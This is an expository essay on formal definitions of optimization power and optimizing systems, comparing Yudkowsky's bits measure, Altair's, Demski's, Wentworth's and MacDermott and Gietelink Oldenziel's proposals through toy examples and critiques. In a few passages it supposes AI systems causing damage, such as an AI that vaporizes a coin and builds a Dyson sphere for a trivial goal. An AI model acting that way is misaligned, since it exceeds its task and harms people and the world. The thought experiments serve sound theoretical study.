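# Definitions of Optimization Power and Optimizing Systems, and Whether They Have Been Measured

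## What the definitions are for and the ideas they use

In writing on AI safety, optimization means pushing the world towards outcomes that would be unlikely if nothing were pushing. The stock example is a chess program that wins game after game. Another is natural selection, which has no mind behind it. This meaning is broader than the one in mathematics and computer science, where optimizing means finding the input that makes a function largest or smallest. Since 2008, writers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) have proposed several precise definitions of the broader notion but have not settled on one. Dovetail, a research group that works on the mathematical theory of agents, reports on its wiki page *Defining optimization* (as of March 2026) that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and that people tend to feel they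 know one when they see it.

The gap matters because arguments about AI risk depend on the idea of optimization. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *Optimization* (2008) that a "powerful optimization process" is exactly the concept needed to discuss an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. If a machine can steer events to a catastrophe, the catastrophe is just as bad whether or not the machine deserves to be called intelligent, and a machine with very little ability to steer events can do little harm or good.

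*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that training leaves a systematic discrepancy between what a developer intended and what the model does. The discrepancy hardly shows in many situations, but it can produce serious failures under strong optimization pressure. This effect is known as Goodhart's law, which says that a proxy optimized hard enough can stop tracking the goal it stands for, or even move against it. The paper adds that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. "Strong" and "breaking point" both refer to positions on a scale, so someone has to specify the scale before anyone can check how far along it a system has gone.

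Other arguments are about what kind of thing a model is. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, write that large language models are natively dynamical systems (systems whose state changes over time according to a rule), not optimizers, and that training has to make them act like optimizers. They expect that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They took the errors of models from mid-2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, on multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety evaluations, and split them into a systematic part and a part that varies from run to run. The varying share, which they call incoherence, grew as the models reasoned for longer. This does not measure whether a model is an optimizer, since a model that answered B to every question would score zero for incoherence without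 optimizing anything. A critical reply, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), makes the related objection that the paper shifts from the technical definition of "incoherence" to the ordinary English meaning of the word.

### How much, and whether

The argument from Goodhart's law depends on how much optimization there is, whereas the argument of Hägele and colleagues depends on whether a model is an optimizer. The literature often conflates these questions, although a good measure of the amount of optimization need not show whether a model is an optimizer.

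The confusion between measuring optimization and defining it came up in the discussion below *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), by MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel. One commenter objected to defining optimization by how surprising a result is, since an observer who knew everything would never be surprised and so would never find an optimizer. Alex Altair, who was drafting a formal account of optimization at the time, replied that surprise measures "how much it's happening" and was never meant as the definition. Similarly, length measures how much of an object there is, but "thing with a length" is not what "object" means. This answers the charge of circularity, but the measure itself still depends on what the observer knows.

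Something can score high on a measure of optimization without being an optimizer. Water in an open bottle could end up almost anywhere, but adding a cap keeps it in a small space. This tiny change to the system enormously reduces the range of possible futures, so a measure based only on that reduction would give the cap a high score. *Defining optimization* notes that hardly anyone would call a bottle cap an optimizer.

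Whether a ball rolling into a valley optimizes is less settled. Dovetail's researchers accept that it does, but consider agents the more interesting cases. Yudkowsky leans the other way. The question on LessWrong's reference page *Optimization* (2026), which he last edited in May 2026, is whether assuming a target makes the outcome easier to predict. Anyone who plays the chess program Stockfish can predict that it will win, but not its next move. For a ball on a complicated mountain, following the slope from point to point until the ball gets stuck in a pit gives a better prediction than assuming that it will find a fast way to the bottom. On this view, Stockfish is more of an optimizer than the ball, even if an observer could fully know how both work.

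### Eight squares

A small example illustrates the ideas behind the definitions. A counter moves along a track of eight squares, numbered 1 to 8, and eventually comes to rest on one of them. The eight resting places are the *outcome space*, the set of all results that count as possible. Somebody has to choose that set. If square 1 is a pit and an observer counts eight ways of lying in it as separate outcomes, the same track has fifteen.

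A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worse to better. Here a higher number means a better outcome, but the ordering doesn't specify how much better. Outcomes can tie. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Altair (2023) ranks the eight results of three coin flips by the number of heads, which gives only four ranks. No one has to hold the preference. For a probe rolling down a crater, the ordering is that lower positions are better.

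An ordering of a system's states is enough to tell whether the system is optimizing. If squares are ranked by number, a counter that moves from square 3 to 5 to 7 has climbed the ordering. Dovetail's *Optimization* calls a system whose states climb a given ordering an optimizing system. It reserves "optimizer" for a particular region of the system to which the climbing can be attributed, if there is one. *Order-theoretic optimization*, another page of the wiki, points out that saying one climb is stronger than another requires more than an ordering, typically a probability measure or a utility function.

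A *utility function* gives each outcome a numerical score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the usual way to set the scores, which is to use gambles. For example, suppose square 1 has a score of 0 and square 8 has a score of 1. A person chooses between square 7 for certain and a lottery that yields square 8 with probability p and square 1 otherwise. If the person is indifferent when p is 3/4, square 7 has a utility of 3/4.

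The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If the scale had run from 1 to 5, square 7 would have scored 4, and every old score u would have become 4u + 1. Both sets of scores describe the same preferences, because they lead to the same choice between any two gambles. So "square 7 has a utility of 4" carries no information by itself. The ratios between differences stay the same when the scale changes, so the step from square 1 to square 7 is always worth three times the step from square 7 to square 8. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel conclude that any measure of optimization is very questionable if its value changes when someone multiplies all the utilities by a positive number or adds a constant to them.

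They still wanted a measure that uses utilities. Coming second out of three seems a greater feat when second place is nearly as good as first than when it is barely better than last, but the ordering is the same in both cases. Altair does not use utilities, arguing that they are for choosing between uncertain prospects and that measuring optimization does not require such choices.

Measuring how hard an outcome was to reach also requires a *baseline distribution*, which gives the probability of each outcome if the supposed optimizer were absent or inactive. Suppose the counter, left alone, is equally likely to stop on any of the eight squares, and a device puts it on square 7. The probability of doing at least that well without the device was 2/8, or 1/4. If the track were tilted so that the undisturbed counter stopped on one of the top two squares half the time, that probability would be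 1/2, even though the result and the ranking would be the same.

Information theory expresses such probabilities in *bits*, one for each halving. A probability of 1/4 is two bits, 1/2 is one bit, and one in a million is about 19.9 bits. *Nats* use a factor of e (about 2.718) instead of 2, so two bits are about 1.39 nats. Logarithms are useful here because they make the improbabilities of independent events add up. The probability of achieving the same feat on two separate tracks is 1/16, which is four bits. Yudkowsky's measure of how unlikely an outcome is uses these units, and "optimization power" below always means that measure. Dovetail uses the same phrase for optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics.

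The score depends on every choice made so far. If the fifteen outcomes of the observer who subdivided the pit are equally likely, square 7 scores about 2.9 bits instead of two. A positive score also doesn't prove that an optimizer was at work, because luck can produce one. A counter that lands on a random square with no device scores about 1.09 bits on average, since it sometimes lands high and no result scores below zero. Altair noticed this too and prefers to count the difference between an earlier and a later state of the system.

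Outside toy examples, the baseline is the hardest of these choices. Altair imagines a rocket that carries samples from a distant planet back to Earth. One baseline makes the samples equally likely to end up anywhere in the stretch of space that contains both planets. Another includes only outcomes that release the energy in the fuel, and a stricter one includes only orbits that have that energy and pass through the launch site. The stricter the baseline, the less surprising it is that the samples reach Earth, and the fewer bits are credited to the rocket. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter called finding the right default distribution "the entire problem, basically".

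Some definitions compare whole distributions rather than single results. The *entropy* of a distribution is the average improbability of its outcomes. It is three bits when all eight squares are equally likely, one bit when the counter is equally likely to end on 7 or 8, and zero when it always ends on 7. *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)), where P(x) is the probability of x when the device is running and Q(x) is its baseline probability.

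A device that always delivers square 7 has a KL divergence of three bits from the even baseline, and so does a device that always delivers square 1, the worst result on the track. KL divergence ignores how the results are ranked, so a large value shows only that the device changed what happens. It is also asymmetric. Swapping P and Q makes the divergence infinite for either device, because the baseline gives some probability to squares that the device never reaches.

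The ideas above leave out how the counter moves. Another line of work, which includes Flint's definition of an optimizing system, starts there. Suppose that a counter on square 4, 5 or 6 moves up one square at each step, a counter on 8 drops back to 7, and a counter on 7 stays put. A counter on 2 or 3 slides down to the pit at square 1 and stays there. Squares 7 and 1 are then *attractors*, states that the system tends towards and returns to after a small disturbance. The *basin of attraction* of square 7 is the set of starting points that lead to it, squares 4 to 8. A counter knocked from 7 back to 5 returns to 7, but one knocked back to 3 ends in the pit. If the counter starts on a random square, it has a three in eight chance of ending in the pit and a five in eight chance of ending on square 7, so the entropy of its position falls from three bits to about 0.95.

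### When a definition counts as applied

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that optimization power could not be calculated exactly for the vast majority of real-world problems, and offered the idea as a standard for cruder methods to approximate. LessWrong's page still includes a similar warning. Altair found the calculations easy for coin flips but computationally demanding for realistic systems. A concept can be useful without being calculated, as the ideal of perfect Bayesian reasoning is, but readers should then know which of its uses involved a calculation.

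A definition has been *measured* on a system if someone fixed its inputs (for optimization power, the outcome space, the ordering and the baseline distribution) and computed a number from the system's behaviour. It has been used to *classify* a system if someone reached a verdict with it that could have gone the other way. This second condition excludes verdicts reached by declaring that the exact result was the target all along, because that can be declared for any course of events and so the verdict could never have been "no". For example, if the counter stopped on square 3, one can say it was optimizing for square 3. *Defining optimization* does not treat this as a serious threat to the definitions, but as something a good definition has to clear up.

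A result is *informative* if it provides more information than an ordinary success rate. Suppose the device gets the counter to square 7 or 8 in 90 trials out of 100. An engineer would report 90%, alongside the 25% success rate without the device. Rewriting the 25% as two bits adds no information by itself. The figure in bits would be informative if it supported a sound comparison with a machine that does an unrelated job, or a prediction of what the device will do on an untried track.

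Made-up illustrations count as none of these. Yudkowsky's best-known example is a Toyota Corolla, a car of roughly 10²⁹ atoms. He is surely right that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of those atoms would give a working car, but nobody counted them. The figures for Altair's eight equally likely states are exact, but they describe an invented system, as do the figures for the eight squares.

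## Yudkowsky's measure of how unlikely an outcome is

Yudkowsky's 2008 proposal, *Measuring Optimization Power*, uses a preference ordering over outcomes and a way of weighing sets of outcomes, which can be plain counting if the list is finite. In that case, the method counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that happened, including that outcome itself, and divides by the total number of outcomes. The resulting fraction is the probability that an outcome picked uniformly at random would be at least as good. The negative base-2 logarithm of this fraction is the score in bits.

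*Towards Measures of Optimisation* works through the same case as the counter on square 7, the second best of eight outcomes, and gets −log₂(2/8), or two bits. The best outcome scores three bits and the worst zero. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the fractions quickly become extremely small. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

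Counting treats all outcomes as equally likely. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also give a version that uses a baseline distribution, which Yudkowsky had allowed for:

OP(x) = −log₂ (baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as x)

This measure scores a single outcome, but an action can lead to several. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel therefore score an action a by its expected value, which is the sum over all outcomes x of P(x|a) × OP(x). A late comment on Yudkowsky's post reaches much the same formula using the example of a machine that solves puzzles. Each puzzle has eight states, with six tied for worst, one second best and one best. A machine that always solves the puzzle scores three bits. If it solves two puzzles, the bits add up to six, although the machine is no stronger. A less reliable machine that stops at the second-best state with probability p, and otherwise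 solves the puzzle, has an expected score of 3 − p bits per run. The commenter would call this expected score the machine's optimization power, and the score of a particular run its "optimization pressure".

Averaging has an odd side effect. With eight equally likely outcomes, an action that always secures the second best scores two bits. An action with an even chance of the best and the worst scores 1.5. The safe action comes out ahead, although a preference ordering contains no information about gambles, and a person who cared only about the very best outcome would take the risk. In effect, the average uses bits as utilities. (A later attempt to derive a measure from axioms deals with utilities directly.)

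### What Yudkowsky wanted the number for

Yudkowsky offered the measure as the foundation of his view of intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Under this definition, an intelligent system must hit small targets, and do so in many different domains without wasting resources.

Yudkowsky also wanted to use the number as evidence. The score measures how surprised an observer would be by the result if there were no optimizer, so a very high score should be strong evidence that there is one. But the observer often has to guess the optimizer's preference ordering, and any string of thirty coin flips would score thirty bits if a mind had wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky's answer is that assuming a mind with a certain goal and power makes the observer's description of the world longer, so the assumption has to shorten the description of events by more than it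 adds. Specifying the desired string takes thirty bits, so assuming a mind that wanted it doesn't make the total description shorter. Supposing that a coin that always lands heads wants to do so also doesn't help, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as much.

One commenter found a flaw in using the score as evidence of an optimizer. The score comes from a tail probability, the chance of getting this result or anything better. To decide between two hypotheses, an observer needs a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the actual result is under each. If any optimizer in the area were known to achieve at least 100 bits, a ten-bit result would be evidence against an optimizer, even though chance produces a result at least that good only once in 1,024 tries.

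The commenter allowed that the inference works if an optimizer is equally likely to achieve any number of bits. Even then, the strength of the evidence differs from the score. If an optimizer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100 bits, a result between ten and eleven bits has a probability of 1/100 with the optimizer and 1/2,048 without it, which favours the optimizer by a factor of about 20, not 1,000. Yudkowsky's accounting allows for this correction, because he wanted observers to infer an optimizer's power as well as its goal. But the score measures only how unlikely the result is without an optimizer, and the comparison also requires its probability with one.

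Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked whether an AI that uses its intelligence to improve itself would get growing or shrinking returns. He restated the idea of optimization power using the chess computer Deep Blue, which steered the board towards positions it labelled as wins while Garry Kasparov tried to steer it elsewhere. He then suggested that his definition might be the wrong one for this question, even though the growth of intelligence would seem an ideal use for a scale of optimization. He thought it would be wiser to reason about kinds of growth that relate to observable quantities, because the narrowness of a target "does not correspond very directly to most historical observables".

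### Improbable results that are easy to get

Toby Ord, a philosopher, objected in 2008 that the measure can score an easy task higher than a hard one. He imagined two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output has to be an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores lower. Yet a few lines of code can do the first task, while the second seems to require much more intelligence.

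Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because a person sees the short program at once and doesn't notice the work of inventing it. The first task would be the harder of the two for someone who could only submit random strings to a black-box tester. He concluded that "impressiveness" is a complicated human notion that must be built from the more primitive notion of optimization. People give no credit for solutions that seem obvious to them. They also credit a program only once, for being written, however many problems it solves. Deep Blue's programmers did their work once, even though the machine had to optimize every game separately.

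This defends the arithmetic, but it also shows how much the score depends on the baseline. A random string is a strange baseline for a programmer's output. Another commenter mentioned the Solomonoff prior, which in effect draws random programs, so strings that short programs can print are more likely. If a 100-bit program can print ten million zeros, the baseline probability of that string is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the score for Ord's first task falls from nearly ten million bits to at most a hundred. The song presumably needs a longer program, so it would score higher. Changing the baseline can therefore put Ord's two tasks in the order he expected.

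Yudkowsky's measure can give the same score to tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a discussion that Stuart Armstrong started to find out whether an agreed measure existed, includes an example with two tasks. One is to find the number that must be added to x to give z, and the other is to find values of true and false that satisfy a logical formula. If each has one right answer of 100 binary digits, a blind guess is equally likely to succeed at either, so each is worth 100 bits. But the first task is subtraction, while no known method solves every problem of the second kind in a reasonable time. Using random programs as the baseline doesn't help, because a very short program can find the answer by trying every combination, even though it would take far too long.

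The formula has no term for time. A critic in Armstrong's thread complained that exhaustive search, which tries everything, would therefore get the highest possible score. A defender of the measure answered that the time and resources a system uses affect its score indirectly, through what it achieves. If someone will destroy an AI unless it produces something within a year, and it spends the year on exhaustive search, it will achieve nothing and score zero. The critic pointed out that the same search would then get different scores when run for ten minutes and for ten years. The defender agreed, saying that the score applies to a particular system, including its code, hardware and power supply, and not to an algorithm alone.

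That seems right, and it refutes the claim that exhaustive search always does best. It also means that an algorithm's optimization power can be stated only for a given budget. One commenter on the 2008 post had confused power with effort for years. The commenter defined power as a mind's effect on the world, whatever goes on inside it, and said that effort depends on the search method and the resources each step uses. Researchers studying AI agents later tried to measure resource use directly.

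How hard an outcome is to reach depends on the shape of the problem as well as its size. A commenter whom Yudkowsky addressed as David compared a landscape that has one hill with an equally large one that has many peaks. A random point is equally likely to be the summit in both. A climber who only steps upwards reaches the top of the single hill but gets stuck on a minor peak in the other landscape, so finding the highest point there seems more impressive. Yudkowsky treated this difference, too, as a matter of effort, since a problem that is trivial for one mind may baffle another. He argued that if easy problems didn't count, the discovery of a program that provably plays perfect checkers would mean that playing checkers takes no optimization power, yet he considered that program the most powerful optimizer possible for the game. David's alternative was to average an optimizer's results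 over a whole class of landscapes, which would distinguish the simple climber from a better one but would require someone to choose the class.

Another commenter noted that many search spaces have no natural boundary, and that enlarging them often makes the problem no harder. For example, compressing the human genome means looking for a short program that prints it, and this is about equally hard whether the search covers all programs of up to one gigabyte or up to ten. A gigabyte is eight billion bits, so raising the limit from one gigabyte to ten multiplies the number of programs by about 2 to the power of 72 billion. Under the counting rule, the same short program would then score 72 billion bits higher.

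### Passwords, money and a coin

A commenter, Robin, asked what distinguishes intelligence, on this account, from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't equate intelligence with a raw number of bits in an arbitrary domain, and left the rest of his answer for his next post. A later commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now bring about far less likely outcomes than Einstein could, through an action that would never occur to Einstein, but nobody would call the idiot more intelligent.

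These cases are objections to using the measure for intelligence. They are weaker objections to using it for optimization, and counting money may even be an advantage when judging danger, because an AI with a large bank account can do more harm than the same AI without one.

One commenter described the more awkward reverse case, in which a vastly intelligent AI runs on a computer that has sensors and electricity but no way to affect anything. The AI scores zero because it steers nothing, but its score may become huge if someone plugs in a network cable. The score applies only to the AI's present circumstances, while a developer deciding whether to plug in the cable needs to know what the AI could do once connected.

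The same goes for an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads the next time someone flips it. The coin would have failed to land heads about half the time anyway, so success scores at most about one bit. The score is still about one bit in the commenter's story, where the AI vaporizes the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere (a shell around a star that captures its energy) to power an endless check that the coin is really gone.

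Changing the probability of heads doesn't fix the measure here, because the ordering has only two ranks and neither takes the sphere into account. Armstrong's thread contains the start of an answer. He had earlier suggested ways to measure how little an AI disturbs the world, and he proposed using them in reverse, to detect large deviations from the status quo. Such a measure would register the sphere, but it would measure something other than optimization, because an explosion also changes a great deal without aiming at anything. The coin is probably the most damaging of these examples for AI safety, because Yudkowsky wanted a concept for machines that could harm humanity on a global scale, and his measure gives a machine that takes apart a solar system no higher a score than a lucky coin flip.

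### Who supplies the baseline

Several of these problems stem from the choice of baseline distribution, which the plain counting rule hides but does not remove. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave the example of a ranking with "the laws of physics continue unbroken" at the top and a huge number of ways for the laws to break below it. Under the counting rule, anything that leaves physics alone is a very powerful optimizer. To avoid this result, the baseline has to give the outcomes with broken laws a low probability.

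Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, argues in *Meaning and Agency* (2023) that the natural baseline, what would have happened without the optimizer, is harder to determine than it seems. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. One possible baseline is a trip in which the friend turns at random at every intersection, and the measure would be how much better the real trip went. But this baseline doesn't follow directly from Yudkowsky's beliefs. He expects to reach the airport promptly whichever turns the friend takes, because he believes that the friend is competent and trying to get there. Relative to those beliefs, a prompt arrival is unsurprising, so it would count as almost no optimization.

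Yudkowsky's baseline requires him to forget that the friend is an agent while keeping everything else he knows about cars, streets and airports. Demski accepts that it is often clear how to do this in a particular case, but he doubts that anyone could write down a general procedure without including an "agency detector", which draws a line around the agent so that the observer knows what to forget. If he is right, the measure can only be used to check agents that someone has already found.

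A commenter found the deletion less strange than Demski did. The commenter argued that people who admire a friend's competence compare what the friend did with what they imagine a typical person would have done in the same situation. Demski agreed that people can do this, but remained sceptical that a satisfying mathematical version exists.

Even after someone has drawn the line, they still have to choose what replaces the friend in the baseline. Suppose the trip has ten intersections with three exits each, and only one route gets to the airport on time. A driver who turns at random finds that route once in 59,049 trips on average, so arriving on time scores about 15.8 bits. If the baseline is a typical local driver who is on time in half of all trips, it scores one bit. If the baseline is an empty driver's seat, the car never arrives and the score is infinite. All three are reasonable readings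 of "without the friend". The numbers are invented, but data about real traffic would not settle which reading to use.

Demski's own proposal uses the observer's honest beliefs without deleting any of them. Alice *endorses* Bob as pursuing a goal if, on learning what Bob chose, she would make the same choice herself were she pursuing that goal. For example, if Bob has peeked at a flipped coin and Alice hasn't, she will adopt his opinion about how it landed. But endorsement is a yes-or-no judgment, not a quantity. Demski suggested ranking one agent above another if Alice would still follow the first after hearing from the second, and expected the ranking to be consistent. A commenter then constructed a case in which Alice follows Y over X and Z over Y, but does not always follow Z once she has heard from X, because all X does is reveal when Z has made a mistake.

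Another commenter asked whether Alice would fail to recognize a chess player weaker than herself, since she wouldn't copy that player's moves. Demski answers such objections by saying that she can judge from a more limited perspective, with less data or computing time. That may work, but someone then has to choose how limited the perspective should be, which is not obviously easier than choosing a baseline.

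#### The observer who knows everything

Garrett Baker went further than Demski, objecting that an observer who knew everything would never be surprised and so would never find an optimizer. Baker compared the measure to defining "atom" by checking how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world, a definition that could not support an atomic theory.

A defender of the measure answered with the example of a robot that tidies a room. The owner gives the room a 1/2,048 probability of being tidy without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits when it tidies the room. The score doesn't depend on uncertainty about the robot, whose behaviour the owner may know perfectly. If the owner becomes surer that the room would have stayed untidy without the robot, the score goes up.

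So Baker's conclusion doesn't follow if the baseline describes a world without the robot, but the measure still has a problem. In a deterministic world, an observer who knew everything would know exactly how the room would have looked without the robot. If it would have been at least as tidy, the robot scores zero. If not, the robot achieved something with a baseline probability of zero, and its score is infinite. Every successful optimizer would get the same infinite score, so the measure gives a useful number only if the observer is ignorant of something. Yudkowsky accepted a version of this in 2008, when he wrote that whether it is useful to describe a thing as an optimizer depends on the observer, and that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of humans that way.

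A critic objected that the world goes only one way, so a world without the robot is imaginary. The defender proposed using two real trials instead. The first would set up the messy room, put the robot in and record what happens. The second would set up the same room again without the robot.

This is the most practical suggestion in the discussion, but it limits the scores that anyone could verify. If an experimenter leaves the messy room alone a thousand times and it never tidies itself, they can conclude by standard statistics only that the chance is probably below about 3 in 1,000, which supports a claim of about 8 bits. Supporting the robot's 11 bits would take around 6,000 trials, and each further bit doubles the number. No such experiment could verify scores for the results that first interested Yudkowsky, which are far less likely than one in a trillion. The baseline for those has to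 come from a model, so the score can be only as accurate as the model.

#### Altair's reply

Altair replied to Baker that surprise measures how much optimization is happening but doesn't define it. On this view, optimization is defined as movement up an ordering. Gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks) and natural selection both move up an ordering without a utility function. The movement also doesn't depend on what an observer knows, so the robot's room goes from untidy to tidy whoever is watching.

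This successfully answers the charge that optimization vanishes when the observer learns enough. But it addresses only whether a system optimizes, and many systems qualify easily. When a commenter on Altair's *Draft* suspected that a solar flare would qualify, Altair agreed that it probably would. Altair thinks the really dangerous AIs will be agents, which are a special kind of optimizer, and that it makes sense to understand the general kind first. That is a reasonable research plan, but we can't learn much about danger from the definition until someone adds either a theory of agents or a measure of how much a system optimizes.

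An ordering of states alone can't provide the measure. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that ranks are enough to identify the smallest, largest or middle step of a system's path, but give no good way to add the steps up. It mentions Altair's measure, which assigns probabilities to the states, as one solution. Altair subtracts Yudkowsky's score for the earlier state from the score for the later one, so a system gets no credit for where it started and loses bits when it moves to a lower-scoring state.

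The difference between two scores still depends on the baseline, which reflects what the observer expected. Suppose three coins are ranked by the number of heads, and somebody turns a row with one head into a row with three. If the baseline is fair coins, one head scores 0.19 bits and three heads score 3, so the change is worth 2.81 bits. If the baseline is coins that land heads nine times out of ten, the same change is worth about 0.45 bits.

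One participant in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* hoped to base a more objective measure on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. A system would be optimized, regardless of the observer, if its state became simpler in this sense. The mathematics was unfinished. The idea also seems to give up the preference ordering, since an empty room is simpler than a tidy one, but the owner of a cleaning robot would prefer the tidy one.

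### No real system

Yudkowsky's two accounts and the discussions that followed them contain no score for a real system. The robot's 11 bits come from made-up odds, Ord's figure of 9,999,999 comes from a thought experiment, and the puzzle machine's score of three comes from a puzzle invented to keep the arithmetic simple. In 2012, Armstrong asked for a fully defined measure that people agreed on, and one reply was that probably nobody had produced a formalization yet.

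Deep Blue would have been an obvious candidate for this measure. A chess game has three results whose ranking is undisputed, so only the baseline is missing. A player who chose legal moves at random would almost never beat Kasparov, and no feasible number of games would be enough to estimate how often it happened. With that player as the baseline, Deep Blue's win would be worth a large but unknown number of bits. The same win would be worth only a bit or two if the baseline were a player as strong as Kasparov.

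## The attempt to derive a measure from axioms

Claude Shannon made the vague word "information" precise in 1948 by listing properties that a measure of information ought to have and showing that essentially one formula has them all. In 2023, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to do the same for optimization in two posts. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, published in May, reviewed earlier proposals. *Optimisation Measures*, published in August, listed requirements for a measure and proved that they leave little besides expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

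One of their counterexamples is simple enough to test every proposal on. It has three outcomes, with utilities 0, 3 and 4. The baseline makes them equally likely, so doing nothing has an expected utility of 7/3, or about 2.33. Action A always gives the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3. Action B gives the worst or the best outcome with equal chance, so its expected utility is 2. Anyone with these utilities should rank A first, doing nothing second and B last.

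Yudkowsky's measure reverses that order. It gives the worst outcome 0 bits, the middle one 0.585 and the best one 1.585, so A scores 0.585 bits and B averages 0.792. A also scores lower than doing nothing, which averages 0.723 bits.

### Measures that use utilities

Armstrong had complained in *How to measure optimisation power* that Yudkowsky's bits measure how hard a solution would be to find, not how good it is. An AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and he saw no reason to fear such an AI. One reply attributed the small improvement to the problem itself. If half of all solutions already achieve 99% of the possible value, another hundred bits of searching can't add much. That is a fair defence of the bits as a measure of difficulty, but someone worried about an AI's effects still needs a second number to measure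 how good the solution is.

Armstrong also considered uncertain results. On the track of eight squares, an even chance of square 5 or square 8 averages two bits, the same as square 7 for certain. If the utility of square 8 rises to ten trillion, the gamble becomes far better than square 7, but the bits don't change. He then tried counting every possible gamble as a separate outcome. This made things worse, because reaching square 8 for certain is a single point in a continuous space of gambles, so it has probability zero and an infinite score.

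Altair (2012), in *Mathematical measures of optimization power*, started from expected utility and asked how fast it rises while an optimizer acts. He wanted the measure to be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted constant optimization power to produce exponential growth, since optimizers tend to use their gains to improve themselves.

The rate of change alone fails the second test, because a constant rate gives linear growth. Dividing the rate by expected utility gives exponential growth, but when expected utility is negative and falling, the two minus signs cancel and the score is positive. Altair therefore divided by the absolute value of expected utility. He was unhappy with this because the absolute value seemed ad hoc to him and the formula is undefined when expected utility is zero.

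The score also depends on where the utility scale has its zero. For a single action, the equivalent formula divides the gain in expected utility by the size of the baseline's expected utility, so A scores 2/3 divided by 7/3, or 0.29. Adding 1 to all three utilities doesn't change the preferences, but it lowers A's score to 0.2. Altair suggested that utility might have a real zero, because an optimizer with no resources can't do anything. He recognized that this would require utility to mean more than it does in the standard theory.

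One commenter thought that constant power should produce slower than exponential growth, and that exponential growth should require increasing power. Another suggested dividing the gain by the standard deviation of the expected utilities of the agent's options, so that the result doesn't depend on the unit or the zero of the utility scale. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) called Altair's attempt promising but inconclusive.

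The third measure MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried replaces the baseline probability of doing at least as well with the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached, counting utility upwards from the worst outcome. This share doesn't depend on the unit or zero point of the utility scale, but it still ranks the two actions wrongly. The middle and best outcomes supply all the utility above the worst one, so A scores 0 bits and B scores 0.40.

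*Towards Measures of Optimisation* rejects the measure because it is sensitive to outcomes that never happen. The paper states that adding a terrible outcome with zero probability can make the score arbitrarily low, but the formula doesn't do this. As the added outcome gets worse, the differences between the real outcomes become negligible by comparison, and the score approaches Yudkowsky's. For example, adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 raises A's score from 0 to 0.583 bits. The paper is still right to reject the measure, because an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score.

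### Utility as code length

The remaining proposal in their review looked more promising because it produces bits directly from utilities. John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) treats optimizing as making the world easy to describe in a particular code. An efficient code gives short descriptions to whatever its designer expects to be common, as Morse code does with the letter "e". If a code is designed for a world that probably contains a house, a finished house takes fewer bits to describe than a pile of lumber, so building the house shortens the description.

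Wentworth showed that any utility function can be turned into such a code. In base 2, each outcome x is assigned a probability P(x) proportional to 2^u(x), where u(x) is its utility. An efficient code uses −log₂ P(x) bits for x, so the code for x has length equal to a constant minus u(x). The action with the highest expected utility therefore also gives the shortest expected description of the outcome.

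For utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the weights are 1, 8 and 16, which sum to 25, so the probabilities are 1/25, 8/25 and 16/25. The code lengths are 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. Under the baseline, a description takes 2.31 bits on average. A shortens this by 0.67 bits to 1.64, and B lengthens it by 0.33 bits to 2.64. These are exactly the amounts by which A raises expected utility and B lowers it.

If someone doubles the utilities to 0, 6 and 8, the weights become 1, 64 and 256. The baseline now takes 3.66 bits and A takes 2.33, so A saves 1.33 bits. The saving has doubled, although the preferences and the action haven't changed. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that these bits are only renamed units of utility and can't serve as a scale for optimization.

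Wentworth had already pointed out this freedom in his own post, where every utility function corresponds to a family of codes, one for each positive multiplier. He wanted firmer foundations for the theory of agents, and his result does give a new way to think about agents. It splits the expected description length into the entropy of the outcomes and the KL divergence between the actual distribution and the one the code was designed for. In the example, this divergence is 1.64 bits for both actions, and B is worse because its coin toss adds one bit of entropy.

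Leon Lang, reviewing Wentworth's post, compared this to machine learning in reverse, because the optimizer adjusts the world to fit a model instead of adjusting a model to fit the world, as training usually does. MacDermott later noted that neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference contains the same construction, with preferences written as a probability distribution.

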